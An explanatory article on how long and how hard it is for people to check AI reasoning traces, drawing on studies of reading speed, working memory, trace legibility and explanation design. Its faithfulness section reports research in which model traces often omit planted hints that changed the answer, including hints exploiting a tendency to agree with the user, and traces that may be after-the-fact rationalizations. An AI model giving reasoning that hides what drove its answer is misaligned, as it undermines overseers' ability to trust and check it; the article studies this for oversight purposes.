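# The cognitive cost of reviewing AI-generated reasoning and its effect on the speed of human oversight

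## What it means to review a model's reasoning

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. For large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, much of this work is reading. The model gives an answer and some account of how it got there, and a person reads both and decides whether to rely on the answer. Researchers consider reviewing outputs key to overseeing any AI system, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with AI agents. Product notices and policy guidelines also urge ordinary users to review outputs, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users mostly lack the means to do it well.

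In a review, a person examines an AI output and its stated reasons, then accepts, rejects or corrects the output. The verification cost is the time and mental effort the person needs to establish whether the output is right.

### What there is to read

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. The software developer Armin Ronacher wrote in an August 2026 blog post that traces "really are just text", and that training gets the model to write into a scratchpad before it writes the final answer. In gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, one marker opens an "analysis" channel and another opens a "final" channel, and the surrounding software sends the text from each to a different place.

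Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, note that reasoning traces contain planning, expressions of uncertainty and apparent realizations as well as deductions. They count each sentence as one step. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, split traces at blank lines instead, which gives longer steps, yet a small model in its "thinking" mode still wrote hundreds of steps per problem, sometimes more than a thousand.

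An explanation is any account of why an AI system gave its output, such as a trace, a two-sentence justification or a highlighted passage in a document. A model produces each word based on all the text before it, so a trace that comes before the answer can shape the answer, unlike a justification added afterwards.

Customers of the leading AI companies seldom see a model's full reasoning trace. No setting returns the raw chain of thought of a Claude model. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* explains that the available text is a summary written by a different model. On Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent models, even the summary is hidden unless the developer requests it. The Claude app shows an expandable "Thinking" section with a timer above the answer. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models, which can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments),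 and provides a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, with the final output returned by default and summaries optional. Full traces come mainly from models that people can run themselves. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives hosting companies a convention for passing on the raw text, which OpenAI's own hosted models don't provide.

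A reviewer may therefore see many pages of reasoning trace, another model's one-paragraph summary of it, or only the answer. Levy and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 because those models are publicly available, and their findings about full traces may not hold for the summaries that most paying customers read.

### A review, step by step

Suppose an accounts clerk asks a model for the last day on which the firm can pay an invoice. The invoice bears the date 1 February 2028 and allows 60 days. The model answers "2 April 2028" and shows this (invented) trace:

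1. Payment is due within 60 days, so I count 60 days forward from 1 February.
2. February has 28 days, so 28 days takes me to 1 March.
3. That leaves 60 − 28 = 32 days.
4. March has 31 days, so 31 more days takes me to 1 April, with one day left.
5. Wait, should the invoice date itself count as day one? Terms like these normally run from the day after, so nothing changes.
6. One day after 1 April is 2 April.

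The clerk first reads the trace, which goes quickly because it has high legibility, meaning that a reader can easily follow and check it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade legibility from 0 ("totally unintelligible") to 4 and don't deduct points for length or wrong turns. When they had an AI grader apply this scale to correct answers from five models, the average scores ran from 97% to almost 100% of the maximum. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) also penalizes length, repetition and backtracking. Emmons and colleagues say explicitly that legibility has nothing to do with correctness, so the invoice trace would earn full marks on their scale even though its answer is wrong.

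Next the clerk reconstructs the argument by working out which statements the conclusion depends on. The clerk can set aside step 5, which raises a doubt but changes nothing. The rest of the argument consists of a start date, two month lengths and some subtraction. The subtraction is correct, and each line follows from the one before. A clerk who stopped here would approve the payment date.

The clerk can find the mistake only by checking the steps against outside knowledge. The year 2028 is divisible by four, so it is a leap year and February has 29 days. Counting 29 days leads to 1 March and the remaining 31 to 1 April, which is the true deadline. Nothing in the wording of step 2 marks it as doubtful. Step 5, the only step that resembles self-checking, concerns something else, but it could easily reassure a hurried reader. A summary might have made the mistake even harder to find. "Counting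 60 days forward through February and March gives 2 April" is a fair condensation of the trace, but it omits the false premise.

The clerk then decides whether to accept, reject or correct the answer. Accepting it would mean paying a day late. Rejecting it would protect the firm but leave the question unanswered, and correcting it to 1 April would resolve it.

Finally, the clerk sends the judgement back, perhaps to the model in the same conversation or to whoever maintains the system. A thumbs-down shows only that something was wrong, while a note that February 2028 has 29 days identifies the error. Sending the judgement back completes the feedback loop, the cycle in which a system acts, a person judges the result and the judgement changes what the system does next. If the clerk corrects the date without telling anyone, the firm pays that invoice on time, but the next invoice from that February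 may contain the same mistake.

The clerk could also have ignored the trace and counted the days on a calendar, probably in less time. Reading the stated reasoning is one way to check an answer, and it is worth doing only when it takes less effort than the alternatives or catches more errors.

### Soundness and faithfulness

The missing leap day makes the argument unsound, since a sound argument needs true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. But it doesn't show whether the model used those six steps to reach 2 April. That depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the information that matters passes from the prompt through the trace to the answer, and unfaithful when it bypasses the trace, which may still look plausible. For example, the model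 might have learned from its training data that 60 days from 1 February is usually 2 April, and then generated a calculation to fit.

Either route could produce the same six sentences, so a reviewer cannot tell from reading them which route the model took. To find out, someone has to change the trace or the prompt, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a case that separates the two questions. When Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a 50-line animation script, it gave the range of the function call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. The code multiplies a random fraction by 10, rounds down and adds 2, so the true range is 2 to 11. Anyone who reads code can find that mistake without knowing anything about Gemma, but its cause is harder to find. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min",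 and the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30 runs. Only the reruns showed that the names had misled the model. Gemma produced no reasoning trace in this experiment, but Karvonen and colleagues also tried their method on reasoning models, and report many behaviors whose cause was not easy to predict even with the trace in view.

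Models vary widely in how often their traces leave out something that mattered. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints in the prompts, some of which exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, the trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. In the remaining cases, a reader would see an argument for the hinted answer that didn't acknowledge the hint. Young could detect these omissions only by planting the hints and comparing answers with and without them.

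The exact percentages are uncertain, because three automated methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The difference between traces and the answers that follow them is larger. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of answer texts. A reviewer who sees only the answer and its short justification misses most of the available evidence about what influenced the model.

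Traces may deserve more trust on hard problems. Emmons and colleagues argue that a model cannot solve a difficult enough task without writing out its reasoning, whereas on an easy task the trace may be a rationalization after the fact. This seems right, but it does not tell a reader which sentences affected the answer. In one trace on a geometry problem, Du and colleagues compared two steps in which the model appears to look for its own mistake. They reran the model many times from each point in the trace. One step left the probability of reaching the final answer unchanged, and the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%, though the two read almost alike. Levy and colleagues found that people are also poor at guessing which earlier steps influenced a later one.

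The clerk only needs to check that the reasoning is sound, because the invoice is due on 1 April whatever happened inside the model. Faithfulness matters to people who need to know how the model will behave on other cases, such as a developer looking for the cause of a recurring error, or a bank that must know whether the model decided a loan based on the applicant's income or a stray remark in the file.

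### How to tell a good review from a bad one

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong AI output (overreliance) or by rejecting a correct one (underreliance). Judging a set of reviews requires knowing the share of wrong outputs the reviewer caught, the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejected, and how long the reviews took.

Replacing the two shares with the percentage of decisions that were correct is misleading when most outputs are right. Suppose two reviewers are given the same 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. One approves everything after a glance, while the other spends three minutes on each output.

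| | Approves everything | Checks each output |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (overreliance) | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Right outputs rejected (underreliance) | 0 of 950 | 50 of 950 |
| Correct decisions overall | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 940 of 1,000 (94%) |
| Time at 5 seconds or 3 minutes each | about 1.4 hours | 50 hours |

By overall accuracy, the reviewer who never checked anything comes out ahead. The arithmetic behind this is short. If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *u* the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, then

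accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

When *p* is 0.95, catching every error instead of none raises the reviewer's overall accuracy by only five percentage points. Rejecting one in 19 correct outputs lowers it by the same amount. As the model improves, catching its errors has less effect on overall accuracy.

The better reviewer for an organization depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The careful reviewer prevents 40 errors but adds 50 needless rejections, so, leaving time aside, the checking is worthwhile if an accepted error does more than 1.25 times the harm of a needless rejection. A wrong drug dose plainly exceeds that threshold, but a clumsy sentence in an internal memo may not. Time also matters, because the careful reviewer spends 75 minutes of work for every error caught.

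All of these counts require knowing which outputs were wrong. In an experiment the researchers know, often because they planted the errors, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* criticizes the field for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial verification tasks. In ordinary work, nobody has yet noticed the errors that a reviewer accepted, so an office can easily measure how fast its reviewers are but has no direct way to measure how much they miss.

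## Why understanding a reasoning trace takes time

A reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens takes about an hour to read once. This estimate assumes that a token corresponds to 0.75 words of English, a common rule of thumb, and that the reader manages 250 words per minute. For a trace of *N* tokens,

reading time in minutes = 0.75*N* ÷ 250 = 0.003*N*,

which comes to three minutes per thousand tokens. The rule of thumb suits ordinary prose. It works badly for formulas and code, where a single line can take a minute to understand.

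Verifying a reasoning trace takes longer than reading it, because the reviewer also has to remember intermediate results, connect each step to the statements it depends on, work out which attempts the model abandoned, and look up facts. Researchers have measured reading speed far more thoroughly than the time these other tasks take.

### Reading speed

A speed of 250 words per minute is slightly faster than average. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies of 18,573 participants in total and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute, so the 20,000-token trace would take them 50 to 86 minutes. Most of the participants were university students, who may read faster than other people. In one study, students averaged 248 words per minute and a community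 sample averaged 218.

These people were reading for comprehension or pleasure. Brysbaert left out studies in which people proofread or studied a text for facts, tasks that are more like reviewing. But the paper also describes older tests in which people read short paragraphs and marked the one word that didn't fit. They read easy paragraphs at about 309 words per minute, but college-level ones at only 130 to 212. People also slow down when they expect to recall a text without looking at it again.

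| Kind of reading | Words per minute | Minutes for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-of-thumb speed | 250 | 60 |
| Non-fiction, average | 238 | 63 |
| Difficult passages in one experiment | 182 | 82 |
| Finding a word that doesn't fit, college-level text | 130–212 | 71–115 |
| Reading in order to recall | 93–138 | 109–161 |

A reviewer looks for something that doesn't fit and needs to remember what came earlier, so the speeds in the last two rows are probably closer to reviewing speed than the non-fiction average is. Even these speeds may be too high, because readers in the word-spotting tests could identify the wrong word from the paragraph itself, whereas nothing in the invoice trace showed that the leap day was missing.

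People also read more slowly when nobody is watching. In an experiment that Brysbaert recounts, students who read a textbook chapter in a laboratory took 34 minutes, while those who read it at home took 69 minutes and understood it equally well. Wandering attention may explain part of the difference. When researchers interrupted people reading difficult texts, the readers reported unrelated thoughts on 42% of the sentences. They spent about a second longer on those sentences and were less likely to answer a question about them correctly. A reviewer whose attention wanders while reading a trace therefore loses time and may still have to reread the passage.

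### Holding intermediate results

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using, and its capacity is small. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested a limit of about seven items. In 2001 Cowan argued for an average limit of about four chunks, which are groups of items that a person treats as one unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four familiar numbers. The limit also depends on the material, as people can recall around eight digits but closer to six concrete words.

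People remember more when they can silently repeat what they are trying to retain. In an experiment by the psychologists Chen and Cowan, described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who could not do this recalled about three chunks, however long the list was. Reading may interfere with silent repetition because it seems to involve inner speech. Psychologists disagree about what causes the limit. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, many attribute it to a fixed supply of attention, while others propose several separate memory stores. On either account, a reviewer can keep only a few results in mind while reading the next line.

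The invoice trace stays within this limit. To check step 4, the clerk needs the date reached so far, the number of days left and the length of March. In a trace of a hundred steps, a line may depend on a result from several pages earlier, so the reviewer has to scroll up, find that result and confirm that the later step uses it correctly. A trace of *n* steps contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of steps that could be connected, which is 15 pairs for the invoice trace and 4,950 for a trace of 100 steps. Most pairs have no connection, but the reviewer has to work out which ones do.

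*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan et al., 2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 had to find the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 baseball season and give his number of at-bats. Early in the trace, the model hedged its statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the same statistics as established facts, although the model had found no new evidence. Someone who read only the later steps would have no reason to doubt the statistics.

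In educational psychology, cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller examined two things that increase it in a 1999 paper on multimedia instruction. Split attention occurs when a learner has to combine information that appears in different places, and redundancy occurs when a learner has to process the same information more than once. A long reasoning trace can cause both, because its premises are scattered and the model often repeats itself.

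### What an extra line or concept costs

Researchers at Harvard and Google measured how many seconds different kinds of complexity add to a check. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote short sets of if-then rules and told participants that a machine learning system had used them to recommend meals or medicines for aliens. The aliens ensured that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw some observations about an alien, the rules and a small dictionary, for example one listing which foods count as grains. They then did one of three tasks:

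- They worked out a recommendation themselves.
- They checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules.
- They judged whether a change in one observation would alter the verdict on a recommendation.

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, three about meals and three about medicines, and recruited 150 people online for each. They kept only the 367 of 900 people who did well enough on practice questions. They asked participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and analyzed response times only for correct answers.

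Participants took a little over one second longer for each additional line of rules and about two seconds longer for each additional term in a rule's conclusion. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, added about six seconds, as much as five or six lines. Participants needed every concept to reach the answer. Repeating a condition in more of the rules had no clear effect on their time.

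Giving a concept its own name and definition slowed people down. Participants were 8 seconds faster with meals and 13 seconds faster with medicines when each rule stated its conditions in full. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. A reader who meets a defined name has to find its definition, which is like searching a trace for a distant premise, but on a smaller scale.

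Checking a recommendation also took 4 to 16 seconds longer than producing one, depending on the experiment, although people tended to be more accurate when checking. The design may explain some of this difference. Participants always answered the checking question first of the three in each round, and when producing a recommendation they could give any answer that worked. Still, a reviewer cannot assume that checking an answer is quicker than finding one.

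*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) was an earlier study by the same group that used only the checking task. It recruited 600 people and found that each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, more than in the later study, and each new concept added 4.6 to 8.4 seconds. Because the time per line differed about threefold between two similar studies, neither figure can serve as a constant for predicting how long a real trace would take. It is more useful that both studies found that new concepts added more time than extra lines, and that named definitions added time.

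Neither study found that complexity had much effect on accuracy. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, none of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on the share of correct answers. People with no time limit handled harder explanations by spending longer on them. The explanations were much easier to check than a reasoning trace. They had at most about ten lines, fitted on one screen and contained no reversals, and participants could take every rule as true.

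### Reversals and abandoned attempts

A reasoning model often tries an approach, drops it and starts again. The reader has to understand each attempt before finding out whether the model abandoned it. Results from a failed attempt can also reappear later. Chen and colleagues examined a 97-step trace of a subtraction problem in which the model did not reduce a digit after borrowing from it. This led to impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10, and the model went back several times to adjust earlier digits. To follow the calculation, a reader has to keep track of which version of each digit is current.

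An attempt can also stop with nothing in the trace to mark it. In the baseball trace, the model gathered statistics about Roy White and then dropped him without comparing him with the other players. The mistake is a missing step, so a reader can notice it only by remembering that the comparison was due.

Before designing a tool for diagnosing errors in traces, Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models about these difficulties. The respondents were aged 21 to 31, and most were researchers or developers. Eight said they inspected reasoning traces sometimes or often. In an online questionnaire, they read one trace that contained errors and tried to understand it, find the wrong steps and explain what had caused them. Chen and colleagues drew four findings from the answers.

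1. Users looked at different parts of the trace. One began by asking whether the model's plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for errors where the model repeated itself.
2. Long traces overloaded them. Three respondents complained about the length or the lack of a summary, and another remarked that the model tended to forget the logic it had used earlier.
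3. Non-linear reasoning made it hard to connect premises with conclusions. Four respondents reported this problem, and one of them also complained of abrupt jumps between steps.
4. They had few means of verifying what they read. They searched the web or relied on what they already knew, and one wanted a tool that would go through each step and flag possible errors.

A survey of nine people can show that a difficulty exists, but not how common it is. Even if Chen and colleagues had drawn the nine at random from all users, four out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 73%. They instead chose people who knew reasoning models well, so the survey could easily understate the trouble novices would have. They also report the complaint about premises and conclusions in identical words for all four respondents, which suggests they may have ticked a ready-made option.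 The survey findings include neither reading times nor the share of errors that respondents found, so they can't be used to estimate how many minutes a reversal adds to reading time or whether overloaded readers miss more mistakes.

### Looking up facts

Some steps need information from outside the trace, as the leap year did. To test automatic error detection, Chen and colleagues split 13 traces into 2,030 sentences and judged that 1,171 of them made a claim that someone could check against outside facts or by logic. The traces averaged 90 such claims each, ranging from 28 to 154. Assuming 30 seconds per claim, a reviewer would need 45 minutes for the average trace and 77 for the one with the most claims. Many claims are simple sums that a reader can confirm quickly, but an obscure statistic might take several minutes to find.

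Logical errors can take longer to diagnose than factual ones. When Chen and colleagues later tested their tool with 16 people, participants could recognize a factual error as soon as they saw the relevant evidence. To diagnose a subtle logical error, they had to reconstruct the argument and compare it with the original problem, which sometimes required specialist knowledge.

### Measuring legibility with weaker models

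Timing people on thousands of long traces would be very expensive. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* instead uses automatic measures on 84,396 traces from 12 models, which worked on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Three of the measures correspond to burdens on a reader:

- **Length** is the number of tokens or sentences in the trace.
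- **Redundancy** is the share of sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one. A program converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counts the sentence as redundant if its similarity to any earlier sentence exceeds 0.85 on a scale where 1 is identical.
- **Backtracking** is the number of steps at which the model abandons or revises its approach, as judged by another AI model. Human annotators mostly agreed with this judge about whether a trace contained backtracking, but much less about the exact number of times.

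A trace could do well on all three by stating only the answer. The researchers therefore added a fourth measure, transfer utility, which depends on whether a weaker model can continue a partial trace. They gave two small models the first 2% of a trace, then the first 4%, and so on up to the whole, and asked them to finish the problem each time. The score is the models' average accuracy over all cut-off points, so it is high if the early steps already help.

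A companion score captures how evenly the help is spread. If *h*(*x*) is the share of traces for which the weaker model first answers correctly after seeing *x*% of the steps, the score is

−Σ *h*(*x*) log *h*(*x*) ÷ log 50,

where 50 is the number of cut-off points. It equals 0 if the first correct answer always comes at the same point and 1 if it is equally likely to come at any of them.

The results for five of the models on the LSAT puzzles show how much traces differ. Reading times are calculated at three minutes per thousand tokens.

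| Model | Puzzles solved | Average tokens | Minutes to read | Redundant sentences | Backtracking steps | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 2,544 | 7.6 | 13.0% | 2.1 | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 5,293 | 15.9 | 36.1% | 1.7 | 52.6% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 63% | 5,784 | 17.4 | 38.8% | 2.6 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62% | 4,938 | 14.8 | 47.6% | 5.8 | 49.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 28% | 708 | 2.1 | 12.7% | 0.8 | 46.0% |

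These averages would be higher without the researchers' limit of 8,192 tokens per response. Nearly half the sentences in Qwen3-4B's traces largely repeat something earlier, so a reader spends several minutes on text that adds little.

Across all three sets of problems, longer traces tended to have higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models and had the least redundant traces, but it ranked 11th on transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first, although its traces were among the longest and most repetitive. A shorter trace may therefore take less time to read but omit steps that the reader then has to supply.

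Transfer utility also helped predict how well small models could check traces, at least in mathematics. When the researchers planted errors in mathematical traces, a larger share of Phi-3-Mini's warnings were right on traces from models with higher transfer utility (a correlation of 0.90). On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once they controlled for length. They attribute this to missing knowledge, since a small model cannot derive a scientific fact from the trace if it doesn't already know it. A human reviewer who didn't know the fact would have to look it up.

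The researchers used a weaker model as a stand-in for a human reader, and they acknowledge that legibility for people may differ. A small model can process 5,000 tokens in seconds, while a person reads more slowly and can get bored, but may have subject knowledge that the model lacks. The researchers also calculated transfer utility only on traces that had reached the right answer, so it measures how well a trace leads a reader to a correct conclusion. A reviewer also has to notice when a trace is leading to a wrong conclusion, and a trace that is easy to continue could be easy to believe even when it is wrong.

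## When a reviewer decides that checking is worth the effort

A reviewer can accept an AI output in a second, but reading a long reasoning trace can take an hour, so the reviewer has to decide whether to check at all. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is at least partly a choice, though people may not make it consciously. Researchers have often attributed overreliance to mental bias, such as a tendency to stick with the first answer one sees.

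On their account, taken from behavioral economics, people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain by getting it right. Engaging can mean solving the problem alone or checking the AI's answer and explanation. Relying on the AI takes almost no effort but lets its mistakes through. For example, people seldom send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss, because an unprofessional answer could have serious consequences.

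The account also offers a reason why explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. In one, people answered reading comprehension questions with an AI's help, and reading its explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, so the explanation saved them no work. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and that people would check more when a correct answer earned more.

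### The maze experiments

To test this, they needed a task they could make harder without requiring expertise, so they chose mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the one connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. When the AI was wrong, the path shown with its suggestion went through a wall.

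The five experiments had 731 participants, all native English speakers in the United States whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Participants practiced with feedback and then did the test mazes without it. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants did 30 easy and medium mazes, six of them with a wrong suggestion. The other half did 15 hard mazes. Across the experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied three things:

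- **Task difficulty.** The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares.
- **Explanation difficulty.** Participants saw only the suggested exit, a written list of turns ("left, up, right"), or the path highlighted on the maze. Two further versions made errors more obvious: the highlighting either stopped at the wall or turned blue beyond it.
- **Pay.** In one experiment, a correct answer earned 1 cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

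The table shows overreliance in the first experiment as the share of wrong suggestions a typical participant would accept on a typical maze. The percentages are calculated from statistical models in an earlier version of the study, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022; XAI stands for explainable AI). Plain averages over all participants would be less extreme.

| Maze | Suggested exit only | With highlighted path |
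|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 20% | 9% |
| Hard (50 × 50) | 67% | 27% |

Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong exits as the mazes got larger. The highlighted path made no difference on easy mazes, where people could see the answer, and its effect on medium mazes was too uncertain to support a conclusion. On hard mazes, it cut overreliance by more than half.

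The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but participants had to trace them through the maze one turn at a time. On both medium and hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were about five times as high with written directions as with highlighting, and no lower than with no explanation. A reasoning trace is more like the written directions, because the reader has to work through it step by step and relate each step to the problem.

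Making errors more obvious helped further. On hard mazes, none of the 15 people who saw the path turn blue accepted a wrong exit. Each of them received only a few wrong suggestions, so the true rate could be somewhat above zero. Still, the result suggests that people will reject an answer once they can see it is wrong.

Higher pay also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Among 114 people who did hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 2.5 times as high when a correct answer earned 1 cent as when it earned 50 cents. The odds were about 12 times as high without a highlighted path as with one, so showing the path had a larger effect than raising pay fiftyfold, at least at these very low rates of pay.

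The last experiment measured how much people would pay for an explanation. Seventy-six people chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the suggested exit and earning less for a maze that also came with an explanation. The price of the explanation rose or fell with their choices until it settled. By the estimates in the earlier version, people gave up about 27 credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes and 10 on easy ones. In a separate comparison on medium mazes, they gave up about 25 credits for highlighting and 7 for written directions. The sums are tiny, since 100 credits on a medium maze were worth 10 cents, but they follow the same order as the reductions in overreliance.

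The account had less success in two similar studies that Vasconcelos and colleagues began before the mazes. People answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia, with the answer highlighted. The expected effects did not appear, and the researchers stopped both studies early. They suggest that even five paragraphs were too easy, since many participants said they had skimmed for keywords. This is plausible, but unless researchers measure effort independently, they can explain away any failed experiment by saying that the AI's explanation didn't save enough of it. The mazes were also a game with little at stake, and the paths never hid an error the way the invoice trace did.

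### A rule for when to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues leave the weighing of costs and benefits informal. A simple expected-value calculation makes it explicit. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that checking reveals the error, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong output, and *c* the cost of checking. (In the earlier formula for accuracy, *p* was the share of outputs that are right and *c* the share of errors caught.)

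Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs are wrong, that a check reveals 70% of errors, and that accepting a wrong output costs $200. The expected gain from checking one output is 0.05 × 0.7 × $200 = $7. If the reviewer earns $60 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $10 and isn't worth doing. A five-minute check costs $5 and is worth doing if it also reveals 70% of errors. If it revealed only 50%, the expected gain would fall to $5 and the reviewer would break even.

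| Chance that the output is wrong | Expected gain | Ten-minute check ($10) | Five-minute check ($5) | Longest check that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7.00 | loses $3.00 | gains $2.00 | 7 minutes |
| 2% | $2.80 | loses $7.20 | loses $2.20 | 2 minutes 48 seconds |

At three minutes per thousand tokens, a reviewer can read about 2,300 tokens once in seven minutes. Reading a 20,000-token trace would cost $60, so at a 5% error rate it would be worth the money only if a wrong output cost more than about $1,700.

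The formula leaves out the harm of rejecting correct outputs. If checking leads the reviewer to reject 5% of them, and each needless rejection costs $20, the expected gain falls by 0.95 × 0.05 × $20 = $0.95. The formula also leaves out the benefit that a correction can help prevent the same error in later outputs.

People seem to use some version of this rule. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of chatbot users, said they were more likely to check an answer when a mistake would matter more and when the answer seemed illogical. The first reason corresponds to *L* and the second to *p*.

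But reviewers have to estimate *p* for each output, and they may have little information to base the estimate on. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing people how uncertain a language model was. With no such display, participants verified wrong answers about as often as right ones. When they saw an uncertainty rating for the whole answer, they reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, which still left almost half of the wrong answers unchecked. Ratings for individual tokens produced no significant difference.

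The chance of finding an error, *d*, may also fall as errors become more likely. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study, 86% of participants thought they could verify an AI's answer to a simple problem, but only 68% thought so for difficult problems. Participants were judging their own ability, and their actual success could be lower.

### Better models and other people's losses

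If the model improves and only 2% of its outputs are wrong, the gain from checking falls to $2.80, and even the five-minute check is no longer worth its cost. For a given task, each reviewer has less reason to check as the model improves.

A reviewer who stops checking when the model improves can let more errors through. Out of 1,000 outputs from the weaker model, 50 are wrong, and a reviewer who spends five minutes on each output catches 35 and accepts 15. The better model makes only 20 errors, but a reviewer who has stopped checking accepts all of them. The organization's total cost still falls from $8,000 ($5,000 of checking and $3,000 of losses) to $4,000. Stopping is sensible as long as the 2% error rate and the $200 loss per error are accurate. If the error rate later rises, perhaps because people give the model harder tasks, the organization may be slow to notice because nobody is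 checking.

Skipping a check can be reasonable even when the output turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates the quality of a decision from its outcome. In its example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI, yet the usual definition counts this as overreliance whenever the AI is wrong. Experiments that report only how often people accept wrong outputs therefore cannot show how many of those acceptances were poor decisions.

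The rule also leads to different answers for the reviewer and the organization when they have different amounts to lose. Suppose a reviewer who is paid by the item bears a tenth of the $200 loss. At a 5% error rate, checking is worth $7 to the organization but only 70 cents to the reviewer, which covers 42 seconds of the reviewer's time at $60 an hour. A salaried reviewer doesn't lose income by checking, but still bears the tedium and the risk of falling behind. In either case, a reviewer who doesn't bear the full loss will check less than the organization would want.

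Reviewers can also be careful when accuracy doesn't affect their pay. In the first maze experiment, participants received $4 for about 20 minutes whether or not their answers were right, yet they rejected almost every wrong exit on the easy mazes. Flat pay seems to be enough when checking takes only a moment. On the hard mazes, though, a typical participant who was given no explanation accepted two-thirds of the wrong exits.

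### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Their standard for success is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science. Finding a way to color a large network with three colors so that no two connected points match can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed coloring by looking at each connection. A proposed path through a maze is similarly easy to check.

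Most explanations in the research literature don't let a reader check the AI's answer. An AI that rates a film review as positive might highlight the words that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. A reader who looks only at those words will agree, even if the review goes on to call the film terrible. By contrast, if the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a reader can check the AI's answer against a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace as Ulm.

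Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification:

- In 21 results, it didn't, and the person and AI together did not outperform both working alone.
- In three, it didn't, and the pair did outperform both, but they did so without explanations too.
- In five, including the mazes, it did, and the pair outperformed both.

The pattern is striking, but it depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed verification. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no classification is open to dispute.

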